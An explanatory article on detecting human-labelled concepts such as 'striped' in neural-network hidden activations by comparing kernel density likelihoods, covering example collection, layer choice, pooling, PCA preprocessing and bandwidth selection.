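# Detecting human-labelled concepts in a neural network by the likelihood of its hidden activations

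## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Likelihood-based concept detection tests whether a trained neural network represents a property that people can name, such as "striped", when it processes an input. An analyst gathers inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, records the numbers the network computes internally for each, and estimates how those numbers are distributed in each group. The method then scores a new input by how typical its numbers are of each group. It belongs to concept-based explanation, a branch of research that describes neural networks in terms of properties people understand rather than single pixels or weights.

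Suppose a network sorts photographs into classes such as zebra, tiger, horse and sofa by giving each class a score. An analyst feeds it a new photograph of a deckchair and wants to know whether the network detects that the fabric is striped. "Striped" is not one of the classes, so the scores don't directly show this, and the analyst has to look at the steps between the photograph and the scores.

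### Hidden layers and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each of its units, or neurons, turns that list into one new number. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the *activation* of an input is the vector of numbers that one chosen hidden layer outputs for it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split the network at that layer. If $a(x)$ is the activation of input $x$ and $g$ stands for all the later layers, the whole network is

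$$f(x) = g(a(x)).$$

The later layers receive no information about the photograph except $a(x)$, so stripes can affect the output only if $a(x)$ contains some trace of them.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) treats the activation as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. This space can be very large. Many image networks arrange a layer's output as a grid of positions with several numbers at each, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) flattens that grid into a single vector. A 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position gives 100,352 axes.

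Researchers have had some success looking for single neurons that represent a concept, such as a "stripe neuron", but a concept often spreads over many neurons. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), Lee, Lanza and Wermter report work by Fong and Vedaldi in which a weighted combination of filters (the units of an image network) represented a concept better than any single filter did. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, for example to both cats and cars. Räz (2023) discusses these "polysemantic" neurons in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. One proposed explanation is that a layer has limited room, so concepts share neurons. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) found a similar spread in BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector of 768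 numbers. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and number, and needed about 35 of the 768 numbers on average to capture most of what they could extract about a property. A method that uses the whole activation can detect such patterns even if nobody knows beforehand which neurons carry them.

### What human labels add

Here, a *concept* is a property that people can name and label in inputs. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, lists "striped" among the texture concepts and notes that the interesting concepts are mostly those missing from the network's final output, such as body parts in a network that detects pedestrians. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write membership in a concept as a variable $c$ that equals 1 if the object has the property and 0 if it does not. When membership is uncertain, a probability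 replaces this binary value.

Labels connect the activations to a word. With labelled examples, an analyst can choose a property and test whether the activations vary with it. Without labels, an analyst can still find groups of inputs that have similar activation profiles across a layer, as Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) do in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*. One group might contain zebras, deckchairs and barcodes. But somebody would then have to work out what its members have in common, and there may be no group that corresponds to the property the analyst cares about.

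The examples do not fully determine the property, though. Räz distinguishes the extension of a concept (the things that fall under it) from its meaning, and argues that a set of examples fixes only part of the extension. He suggests that a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. The same problem can arise with stripes, because the method uses only the examples and not the meaning of the word "striped". If most of the striped photographs show zebras on grassland, the activations the analyst collects will also reflect grassland, and an indoor photograph of a striped deckchair may score low.

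### Density, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Striped photographs do not all produce the same activation. They produce a cloud of points, crowded in some parts of the space and thin in others. A probability density $p$ describes such a cloud. To get the probability that an activation falls in some region $R$, one adds up the density over that region:

$$P(a \in R) = \int_R p(a)\, da.$$

The density at a point is not a probability, and it can be larger than 1. If a neuron's output is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the density is 2 everywhere in that interval, because the total probability, 2 × 0.5, must equal 1.

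The method needs two densities. The *concept distribution*, $p(a \mid c=1)$, describes activations over inputs that have the concept, and the *background distribution*, $p(a \mid c=0)$, describes activations over inputs that lack it. The *likelihood* is the value of an estimated density at the activation $a^*$ of the new input, so each new photograph has two of them:

$$L_1 = \hat p(a^* \mid c=1), \qquad L_0 = \hat p(a^* \mid c=0),$$

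where the hat marks an estimate. A high $L_1$ means that this activation is typical of striped photographs. It does not yet mean that the photograph is probably striped, since the activation may be just as typical of plain ones, and striped photographs may be rare.

Bayes' rule brings these considerations together. If $\pi$ is the share of striped photographs among the inputs the analyst expects to meet, then

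$$P(c=1 \mid a^*) = \frac{\pi L_1}{\pi L_1 + (1-\pi) L_0}.$$

Suppose the deckchair photograph has $L_1 = 0.6$ and $L_0 = 0.1$, so the likelihood ratio, $L_1/L_0$, is 6. If half of all photographs are striped, the probability that this one is striped is about 86%. If one in twenty is striped, the probability is only 24%, even though the activation and the densities are the same. The base rate matters in practice because analysts often collect equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whatever the proportions outside their dataset.

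The likelihoods in this method come from the activations themselves, but some related work uses the word "likelihood" for a different quantity. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses it for the rate at which a concept predictor outputs "present" or "absent" given the true answer, counted over a labelled test set. That rate also goes into a Bayesian calculation, but it measures the reliability of a finished predictor.

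### Generative and discriminative models

The procedure just described is a *generative* model, so called because one could draw artificial activations from it. It describes how activations are distributed given the concept, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the concept given an activation. A *discriminative* model learns the boundary between striped and plain activations directly, without estimating densities. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses a discriminative model for every layer and concept. The model is a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the concept is present. Most linear probes, the classifiers that researchers commonly train on activations, are also discriminative.

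The published work closest to this method is a generative probe built by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. For a property such as tense, they fitted one Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions) to the vectors of past-tense words and another to those of present-tense words. They also estimated how common each value is, since in Wikipedia text, for example, the third person is more common than the first. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each value for a new word. Statisticians call this model quadratic discriminant analysis. With two values, its boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always flat.

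They took this approach for a practical reason. Finding which neurons carry a property meant testing a great many subsets of neurons, and a Gaussian fitted once to all 768 activations gives the density for any subset with almost no extra computation. By their estimate, the same search with neural-network probes would require training roughly 38,400 of them for a single property.

The weakness of the generative approach is that it depends on accurate density estimates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues concede that the vectors they studied are unlikely to be Gaussian, and expect that a better model of the distribution would give a better probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which uses their probe as a baseline, gives the same warning. For image networks, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023)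 likewise finds no reason to expect normally distributed activation values, and compares them with a statistical test that does not need that assumption. This is the argument for kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small smooth bump on every example and averages the bumps, so the analyst need not assume an overall shape for the distribution.

A discriminative model is easier to learn because it only has to get the boundary right, while a density also has to account for lighting, background and everything else that affects the activation, most of which has nothing to do with stripes. But the generative model can recognise an input that resembles neither group. Given an X-ray image, a linear probe may classify it as striped with high confidence because the activation falls far to one side of its boundary. Two very low likelihoods would reveal the problem, provided the analyst looks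 at them separately, because their ratio alone can be just as misleading as the probe.

### The procedure in four steps

Applied to the deckchair photograph, the method runs as follows.

1. Collect. The analyst picks a hidden layer, passes striped and plain photographs through the network, and stores the activation of each one with its label. The network itself stays unchanged.
2. Estimate. From the stored activations the analyst estimates the concept distribution and the background distribution, usually by KDE.
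3. Score. The deckchair photograph goes through the same network. The analyst evaluates both densities at its activation and compares the two likelihoods, with or without a base rate.
4. Check. The analyst repeats the scoring on labelled photographs that played no part in the estimation, to see whether striped ones really do score higher, and looks for other explanations of a high score, such as the grassland behind the zebras.

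### Three separate questions

Discussions of concept detection easily run together three questions that can have different answers.

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function of the input alone, so it does not depend on the network. For example, people can tell whether a deckchair in a photograph is striped by looking at the photograph.

Stripes can be read from the activations at one layer of one network if some function of $a(x)$ matches the human labels on photographs it was not fitted to. Likelihood scores help to test this. A high likelihood ratio for the deckchair means that its activation resembles those of the striped examples more than those of the plain ones. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because the layer may have discarded the stripes or the estimated densities may be too poor to reveal them.

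The network uses the stripe information in an activation only if changing that information would change the class scores, which depends on the later layers, $g$. A layer can carry information that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues report the standard objection to probing classifiers: an analyst trains the probe separately from the network, so it may detect a mere correlation between activation and concept. The same objection applies to a pair of densities, which the analyst also fits separately. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* therefore distinguishes probes that locate a concept from methods that measure how much it matters for an output. The best known of the latter is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Roughly, it shifts an activation slightly in the direction associated with stripes and measures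 how the score for "zebra" changes.

### Origins

The method combines kernel density estimation, which statisticians developed in the 1950s and 1960s for data of any kind, with concept-based explanation of neural networks, which is much newer. Schwalbe traces concept-based explanation to 2017, when Olah and colleagues published images showing what single features of a network respond to, and Bau and colleagues matched individual filters to a fixed list of visual concepts. She names two 2018 papers, one by Fong and Vedaldi and one by Kim and colleagues, as the cornerstones of later work. Both tie a concept to a direction in activation space instead of to a single neuron. The paper by Kim and colleagues, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, first appeared in November 2017. It uses striped textures as an example and contrasts photographs of striped objects with random photographs,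 so the first of the method's four steps already existed.

No single paper seems to have introduced the complete procedure, which fits kernel densities to both groups of activations and compares likelihoods for each new input. The closest work, by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, uses Gaussians instead of kernels and words instead of photographs. *FI-CBL* (2024) is less similar. It cuts images into patches, sorts the patches into clusters and calculates how probable each cluster is under each value of a concept. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the concept for a new image. The patch vectors come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, so the result describes the image rather than the hidden layers of a classifier that someone wants to explain.

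## Collecting labelled examples and their activations

Before estimating either density, the analyst has to choose which photographs to collect, which layer to read and how to reduce that layer's output to a short vector. A poor choice can make the detector miss stripes that the network does represent, or detect something other than stripes, and no density estimator can correct these errors afterwards.

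### How many examples

Positive examples usually limit the size of the dataset, because somebody has to find and label them. Many studies use Broden, a public collection of images with labels for colours, materials, objects and scenes. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that a typical Broden concept has about 50 examples. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (Chyung, Tsang and Liu, 2019) uses only concepts with at least 1,000 examples, and around 200 met that threshold. It counts an image as positive if any of its pixels has the label, which probably explains much of the difference.

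Random negatives cost almost nothing, and Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much it helps to add more. They held the concept photographs fixed, drew between 10 and 300 random images, and computed a concept activation vector (CAV), the direction that separates the two groups. They repeated this 50 times for each number of images and added up the variance of the vector's coordinates across repetitions. In theory and in their experiments, the variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at one layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the fitted curve was

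$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{7.71}{N} + 0.10.$$

Increasing the number of random images from 10 to 100 cuts the variance from about 0.87 to 0.18, but increasing it further to 300 only reduces the variance to about 0.13. Changing the layer or the normalisation mostly changed the constants, so a different network should show the same pattern with different numbers.

These counts are better treated as a minimum for density estimation, because a density has to describe the whole distribution of activations, while a CAV is a single direction. The curve also leaves out variation from the choice of positives, which is likely to matter more when there are only 50 of them. The examples also have to be reasonably independent, because 200 frames from one film of a zebra contain far less information than 200 separate photographs.

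### Random negatives or matched ones

Some random photographs contain stripes. If a share $\pi$ of them do, their activations follow a mixture of the two distributions instead of the background distribution:

$$p(a) = \pi\, p(a \mid c=1) + (1-\pi)\, p(a \mid c=0).$$

This is harmless if the analyst allows for it. When the random photographs are representative of the inputs the analyst expects, Bayes' rule simplifies to $P(c=1 \mid a^*) = \pi L_1 / \hat p(a^*)$. The deckchair photograph had a likelihood of 0.6 if striped and 0.1 if plain. If 5% of photographs are striped, the mixture density is 0.125 and the probability of stripes is 24%, as before. An analyst who treated the random photographs as all plain would get 20%. The error grows for photographs with clearer stripes, because the concept likelihood divided by the mixture density can never exceed $1/\pi$, which is 20 here.

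Matched negatives are photographs that resemble the positives except for the stripes, such as a plain deckchair for each striped one and a horse on grassland for each zebra. They keep the detector from mistaking grassland for stripes. However, they take more work to collect, and a background distribution fitted only to deckchairs and horses may poorly describe photographs of other scenes, such as kitchens.

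The choice of negatives can change what a detector detects. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions, using 70 images per feature. With random images as negatives, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, which is close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, but features with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures was positively similar only to the CAV for irregular vascular structures. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two features shared a set of negatives. They concluded that neither choice of negatives gave CAVs they could interpret.

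A density method avoids part of this problem, because the analyst estimates the concept distribution from positives alone. The likelihood ratio still depends on the negatives. If every negative shows a plain surface, a checked tablecloth may well get a high ratio for "striped", because it looks more like stripes than like plain fabric. The negatives should therefore include checks, dots and zigzags.

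### Whole photographs, patches and wrong labels

Cropping each positive to its stripes removes the grassland, but the analyst then fits the density to activations from enlarged close-ups, whereas the deckchair photograph is a whole scene. Examples should have the same form as the inputs the analyst will score, so an analyst who fits densities to patches should also cut the new photograph into patches.

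Chyung and colleagues labelled whole photographs with the any-pixel rule, which counts a man with a striped tie as much as a zebra that fills the frame. Requiring the concept to fill a minimum area, say a fifth of the photograph, gives a more coherent set of activations. Position can also bias the examples. In the melanoma study, the CAVs for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues flipped the example images at random, accuracy rose for each of the non-medical features they tested, including dark borders. A flipped copy has to stay in the same part of the dataset as its original, because it is not a new example.

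Some labels will be wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of "striped" photographs that are really plain, and $\delta$ the share of "plain" ones that are really striped. If the errors are random and $r$ is the true likelihood ratio, even perfect density estimation gives

$$\tilde r = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon}{\delta\, r + (1-\delta)}.$$

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true ratio of 6 becomes 4.6, and no ratio can rise above 19 or fall below 1/19. Random errors therefore affect borderline cases only modestly but greatly weaken strong evidence. Treating random photographs as plain is the special case in which $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = \pi$.

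KDE adds a local problem, since each mislabelled photograph gets its own bump. If the bumps are narrow, a plain photograph whose activations lie near those of a mislabelled one will look typical of stripes. Systematic errors are worse, because if labellers keep overlooking faint stripes, both densities shift and the formula no longer applies.

### Choosing a layer

A convolutional network processes an image through small sliding filters. Each unit in an early layer responds to a small region of the image, which is enough to detect colours, edges and repeated patterns. Units in later layers combine many such regions and can respond to wheels or heads.

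Layer-by-layer studies broadly fit this account. BAGEL, the toolbox from *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, detected colours and textures mainly in earlier layers and object parts in deeper ones. The study also tested whether its logistic regressions recover the five concepts that a dataset most strongly associates with one class. On photographs of huskies and wolves, the best block of layers recovered 80–100% of these concepts, depending on the network, compared with 68–80% for the average block. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, supplied the concept labels for these photographs, so the scores partly measure agreement with CLIP rather than with people.

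Chyung and colleagues trained linear classifiers for Broden concepts on each of the four main blocks of ResNet-50. Those on the third block were the most accurate, averaging 84.4%. Colours were generally the easiest concepts to classify in every block, which suggests that simple properties can remain readable well beyond the layers where they first appear. The same seems true of stripes, as Nicolson and colleagues report more than 96% accuracy for "striped" at every ResNet-50 layer they tested.

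The study with the most direct connection to density estimation is by d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*. A self-organising map is a grid of cells, here 15 by 15, on which similar activations land in the same or neighbouring cells. For each layer, d'Aquin recorded the share $Q_i$ of all inputs that landed in cell $i$ and the share $P_i$ of inputs with the concept, and then calculated the relative entropy

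$$D = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

$D$ is the average log likelihood ratio over the concept's examples, except that it uses grid cells instead of a smooth density and compares the examples with all inputs instead of only those that lack the concept. One of the networks read painters' biographies and predicted whether a major museum showed their work. For the two classes it predicted, $D$ ranged from 0.039 to 0.52 and increased from the first layer to the last. That increase is weak evidence, because d'Aquin compared four measures and chose relative entropy partly because it increased in this way. $D$ followed broadly the same pattern in a second network, which estimated people's ages from photographs.

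Other concepts did not follow this pattern. Painters of abstract art stood out most in the layers nearest the input, probably because their biographies use a distinctive vocabulary. Comparing one concept across layers is safer than comparing different concepts, because some artistic movements had little more than 20 painters. Twenty painters can occupy at most 20 of the 225 cells, which inflates $D$ whatever the layer represents.

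The best layer also depends on the network's task. In a small pilot on handwritten digits, Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, found that concept classifiers were more accurate in layers closer to the output. They suggest that concepts closely tied to the classes gradually separate from layer to layer. Stripes help to identify a zebra but not a sofa, so a late layer might keep information about stripes in a network that classifies animals and discard it in one that classifies furniture. A practical approach is to try several layers, choose the one that best separates labelled photographs not used for fitting, and test that choice on photographs used for neither fitting nor choosing.

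### Turning a layer's output into one vector

Flattening a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position preserves information about location. For stripes this is mostly a drawback, because a zebra on the left and the same zebra on the right give very different vectors. Nicolson and colleagues restricted the stripes in the examples to the edges or the middle of the image, and showed that flattened activations can then yield a CAV for stripes in that part.

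Spatial averaging, which BAGEL uses, replaces each unit's grid with its mean over the 196 positions:

$$\bar a_u = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{p=1}^{196} a_u(p).$$

The result has 512 numbers and depends much less on position, but small objects barely affect it. Suppose a unit outputs 5 where there are stripes and 0.5 elsewhere. A striped tie that covers 10 positions raises the average from 0.5 to only 0.73, a change that ordinary variation between photographs could easily hide. A striped deckchair that covers 40 positions raises it to 1.42.

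The third option keeps one 512-number vector per position and scores each separately. This can find the striped tie, but it needs labels that mark where the stripes are. It also makes a dataset look larger than it is. Two hundred photographs yield 39,200 vectors, but vectors from the same photograph resemble each other, so the analyst should split the data by photograph, not by vector.

### Token scores in transformers

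Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, split an input into tokens, which are pieces of words or small squares of an image. Each layer outputs one vector per token. Many researchers use the last token's vector, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text in a left-to-right language model. Others average the tokens' vectors, or use the vector of a special summary token if the model has one.

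Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared these choices with scoring every token and keeping only the highest score. They scored each token by the dot product of its vector with a concept vector, so the comparison is about pooling, not density estimation. They used validation data to choose the layer and threshold for each method and concept. The table shows their test F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1. "Prompt" means asking the model directly whether the concept is present.

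| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Summary token | Prompt | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
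| GoEmotions (text) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest token performed best on every dataset, and the last token did about as badly as a random one. The highest token's advantage over averaging was smallest on OpenSurfaces, which is the closest of the six datasets to stripes because it is a collection of surface materials.

This is because most tokens inside a labelled region score no higher than tokens from inputs without the concept. Even at the best depth, only about 40% of in-concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from inputs without the concept. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of in-concept tokens passed, and lowering it let in more noise than signal. The pattern held for other models and for most kinds of concept vector. The exception was vectors from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to represent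 each activation with a few active features), where the choice of threshold made little difference.

Goldberg and colleagues trace this tail to attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. They analyse an attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out this exchange, that both reads and writes along the concept's direction. In the simplest case, token $i$'s score changes from one layer to the next by

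$$s_i^{(l+1)} = s_i^{(l)} + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j^{(l)},$$

where $\lambda$ is positive and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ grows with the product of the two tokens' scores. A high-scoring token gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more than the rest. If the scores are already skewed upwards, gaps near the top widen fastest. After many layers all the high scorers receive nearly the same boost and their relative differences shrink, but real networks seem to end before that happens. The theory does not explain where the initial skew comes from. In support of it, disabling such heads narrowed the gap between the tail and the other tokens more than disabling randomly chosen heads did.

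The results suggest that averaging activations before fitting a density is risky when a concept occupies a small part of the input. Fitting a density to every token is also difficult, because most tokens in a striped region resemble the background. The likelihood ratio would then be informative mainly in the tail, where there are few examples to estimate it from. One alternative is to fit the two densities to the highest score from each photograph.

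Whichever version the analyst picks, they have to compare whole photographs rather than individual positions. If each position in a plain photograph had a 1% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, 86% of plain photographs with 196 positions would contain at least one that passed. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on each input's highest score.

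### Preprocessing

The 512 averaged numbers are still too many for KDE, which needs rapidly more examples with every added dimension. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and the analyst keeps the first few. With centring and whitening included, the whole step is

$$z = \Lambda_k^{-1/2}\, U_k^{\top} (a - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation, the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ components, and $\Lambda_k$ contains their variances. Centring subtracts the mean. Whitening divides by the square roots of the variances, so that every component has a variance of 1 and one bandwidth (the width of the bumps in KDE) can suit them all. Many analysts also scale each unit to equal variance before PCA, since otherwise a few units with large outputs can dominate the components.

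Whitening magnifies components that contain mostly noise, and it may be impossible without PCA. Four hundred examples vary in at most 399 directions, so in a 512-dimensional space the variance is zero in some directions, and whitening would require dividing by zero.

The main risk of using PCA here is that it ignores labels. The largest differences between photographs may come from lighting or scenery, and the analyst may discard a component that encodes the stripes. To check, the analyst can train one linear probe on the reduced vectors and another on all 512 numbers. If the first does much worse, the reduction has removed information about the stripes.

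Striped and plain examples must go through the same transformation, because densities depend on units. For instance, doubling all of a neuron's outputs halves their density. A shared transformation rescales both likelihoods by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, while different transformations would distort the ratio. For the same reason, raw likelihoods from different layers are not comparable.

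The analyst calculates the means, variances and components from the fitting examples only, stores them, and uses them to transform new photographs. Chyung and colleagues similarly reapplied their averaging and PCA to each new image. Including the test photographs in these calculations would fit the transformation partly to them and make the final test results look better than they should.

### A specification for "striped"

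The following settings would suit a first attempt. The counts are illustrative.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Positives | 200 separate photographs with stripes over at least a fifth of the frame: fabric, animals, walls, road markings, with no single type above a quarter |
| Negatives | 100 matched counterparts and 100 random photographs, all checked by hand for stripes, with some checks, dots and zigzags among them |
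| Held back | 50 more of each group for choosing settings, and another 50 of each for the final test |
| Layer | A middle-to-late convolutional layer with 512 units on a 14 by 14 grid, compared with one earlier and one later layer |
| Pooling | The average over all 196 positions, giving 512 numbers |
| Preprocessing | Each unit centred and scaled to equal variance, then PCA to 10 components, then whitening, all calculated from the 400 fitting photographs together |

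Pooling the two groups for PCA makes the difference between striped and plain photographs contribute to the variance. Components calculated from the striped photographs alone could miss this difference.

The same layer, averaging and stored transformation turn the deckchair photograph into a vector of 10 numbers. They do the same for each of the 400 photographs the analyst will use to estimate the densities.

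## Estimating the distribution of activations for each concept

The deckchair's vector will almost certainly match none of the 400 stored ones, so the analyst has to turn each group's 200 points into a density that has a value everywhere in the space. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, traces this kind of estimate to Fix and Hodges in 1951. They invented it for discriminant analysis, which assigns objects to groups, so that they could classify a new object by comparing estimated densities without rigid assumptions about the shape of each group.

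### The kernel density estimate

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the vectors from the $n$ photographs in one group, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimated density at a point $z$ is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|H|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-z_i)^{\top} H^{-1} (z-z_i)\right).$$

Each term in the sum is a bump, a Gaussian density centred on the example $z_i$. The bandwidth matrix $H$ is the bump's covariance matrix, so it sets the bump's width in each direction and its tilt. The exponent contains the squared distance from $z$ to $z_i$, measured in units of those widths. The factor in front, where $|H|$ is the determinant of $H$, makes the total probability under each bump 1, and dividing the sum by $n$ makes the total under the whole estimate 1 as well.

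If the bumps are round and equally wide in all directions, $H = h^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the formula becomes

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The analyst fits this distribution once to the striped photographs and once to the plain ones, then evaluates both fits at the deckchair's vector to get $L_1$ and $L_0$.

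For example, suppose that in one dimension three striped photographs lie at 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9, three plain ones at −1.0, −0.3 and 0.5, and the deckchair at 1.2. With $h = 0.5$, the striped bumps average 0.59 at the deckchair and the plain bumps average 0.10, close to the 0.6 and 0.1 used earlier.

Andrzejewski, Gramacki and Gramacki (2015) note in *Density Estimations for Approximate Query Processing on SIMD Architectures* that the choice of kernel, which sets the shape of the bump, is not critical, but that the bandwidth strongly affects the result.

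### What the bandwidth does

The same six photographs give very different answers at other bandwidths:

| Bandwidth $h$ | $L_1$ | $L_0$ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.00000000003 | about 12 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.1 |

If the bumps are narrow, the nearest plain photograph is seven bandwidths away and contributes almost nothing, so the deckchair appears certain to be striped, based on only six photographs. Very wide bumps make the two densities nearly the same, so the activation provides almost no evidence either way.

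Larger samples have the same problem in a milder form. Silverman drew 200 points from a density with two peaks and estimated it with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The smallest produced fine structure that was not in the true density, and the largest hid the two peaks. For stripes, one peak might come from photographs of animals and the other from photographs of fabrics. An estimate that merges them puts its highest density between the two, where there may be no photographs.

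Chacón and Duong (2018), in *Multivariate Kernel Smoothing and Its Applications*, describe the choice of bump width as a trade-off between bias and variance. Narrow bumps follow the examples closely, but a second set of photographs would give a noticeably different density. Wide bumps would give a similar density for both sets, but with the same errors in each.

A single bandwidth is also a compromise between the crowded and sparse parts of a distribution. Silverman shows this with the lengths, in days, of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment. A bandwidth of 20 left the long right-hand tail noisy, while a bandwidth of 60 still left a slight bump there and made the main peak too wide. Unusual inputs fall in the tails, so their likelihoods are the least reliable. Variable-bandwidth estimators use wider kernels where examples are scarce, but they add another setting to choose.

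### Rules of thumb

Two formulas give a quick starting point. Both take the covariance matrix $S$ of the examples and shrink it. In the form that R documentation on Quantargo gives,

$$H_{\text{Scott}} = n^{-2/(d+4)}\,S, \qquad H_{\text{Silverman}} = \left(\frac{4}{n(d+2)}\right)^{2/(d+4)} S.$$

These are variances, so the width of a bump relative to the spread of the data is the square root of the factor. For Scott's rule that is $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. With 200 examples in ten dimensions, Scott's rule gives 0.68 and Silverman's gives 0.63. In two dimensions the rules are identical. Some software packages return the variance and others return its square root, and confusing the two here would replace 0.68 with 0.47.

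Silverman's rule is designed for Gaussian data. Chacón and Duong warn that rules of this type tend to smooth too much. This makes sense if the examples form several clusters, because the gaps between the clusters inflate $S$, which makes the bumps wide enough to fill those gaps.

### Cross-validation

A slower approach tests each bandwidth on the data. The analyst removes one photograph, estimates the density from the others, and records the log likelihood of the one left out. Doing this for every photograph in a group gives the score

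$$\mathrm{CV}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat p_{-i}(z_i),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}$ is the estimate without example $i$. The analyst keeps the bandwidth with the highest score. Leaving the photograph out is essential. If its own bump stayed in, the density at its centre would grow without limit as $h$ approached zero, and the narrowest bandwidth would always win.

Copies of a photograph cause the same failure. After averaging over positions, a flipped photograph has nearly the same activations as its original. If only one of them is left out, it has a neighbour at almost zero distance, and the procedure selects bumps that are far too narrow. The analyst should therefore leave out all versions of a photograph together. An outlier can instead force up the bandwidth used for every photograph, because its log likelihood falls so steeply with distance.

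Andrzejewski and colleagues use a different criterion, least-squares cross-validation, which estimates the squared difference between the estimated and true densities. They start from a rule-of-thumb bandwidth $h_0$ and search between $h_0/4$ and $4h_0$. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of examples, which was a serious problem for the databases they studied. But 200 photographs give only 19,900 pairs, and since the distances don't depend on $h$, the analyst can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate bandwidth.

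### The shape of the bumps

A single $h$ is the simplest choice. A separate bandwidth for each dimension lets the bumps stretch along the axes, and a full bandwidth matrix also lets them tilt. Chacón and Duong drew 1,000 points from a two-dimensional density with one peak and steep, slanting contours. The estimate with a full matrix had one peak, but the estimate with separate bandwidths had several, because its bumps could not follow the slant. Chacón and Duong recommend full matrices for general use, but in ten dimensions a full matrix has 55 separate entries, which is a lot to tune with 200 photographs.

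Whitening the data and then using a single $h$ makes the bumps tilt with the data. This is equivalent to setting $H = h^2 S$ in the original coordinates, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of both groups together. Chacón and Duong report that Wand and Jones advised strongly against this choice, because the overall covariance usually does not reflect the local shape of the density. For example, if zebras and striped fabrics lie far apart in one direction, the variance in that direction is large, and whitening stretches every bump across the gap. Whitening is still a reasonable compromise for a small dataset, but an analyst who suspects separate clusters should try narrower bumps than the rules suggest.

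### One bandwidth or two

The two groups can share a bandwidth or each have their own. Separate bandwidths give a better estimate of each group's density when one group is larger or more varied. The plain photographs will often be more varied, since they may show anything from horses to kitchens.

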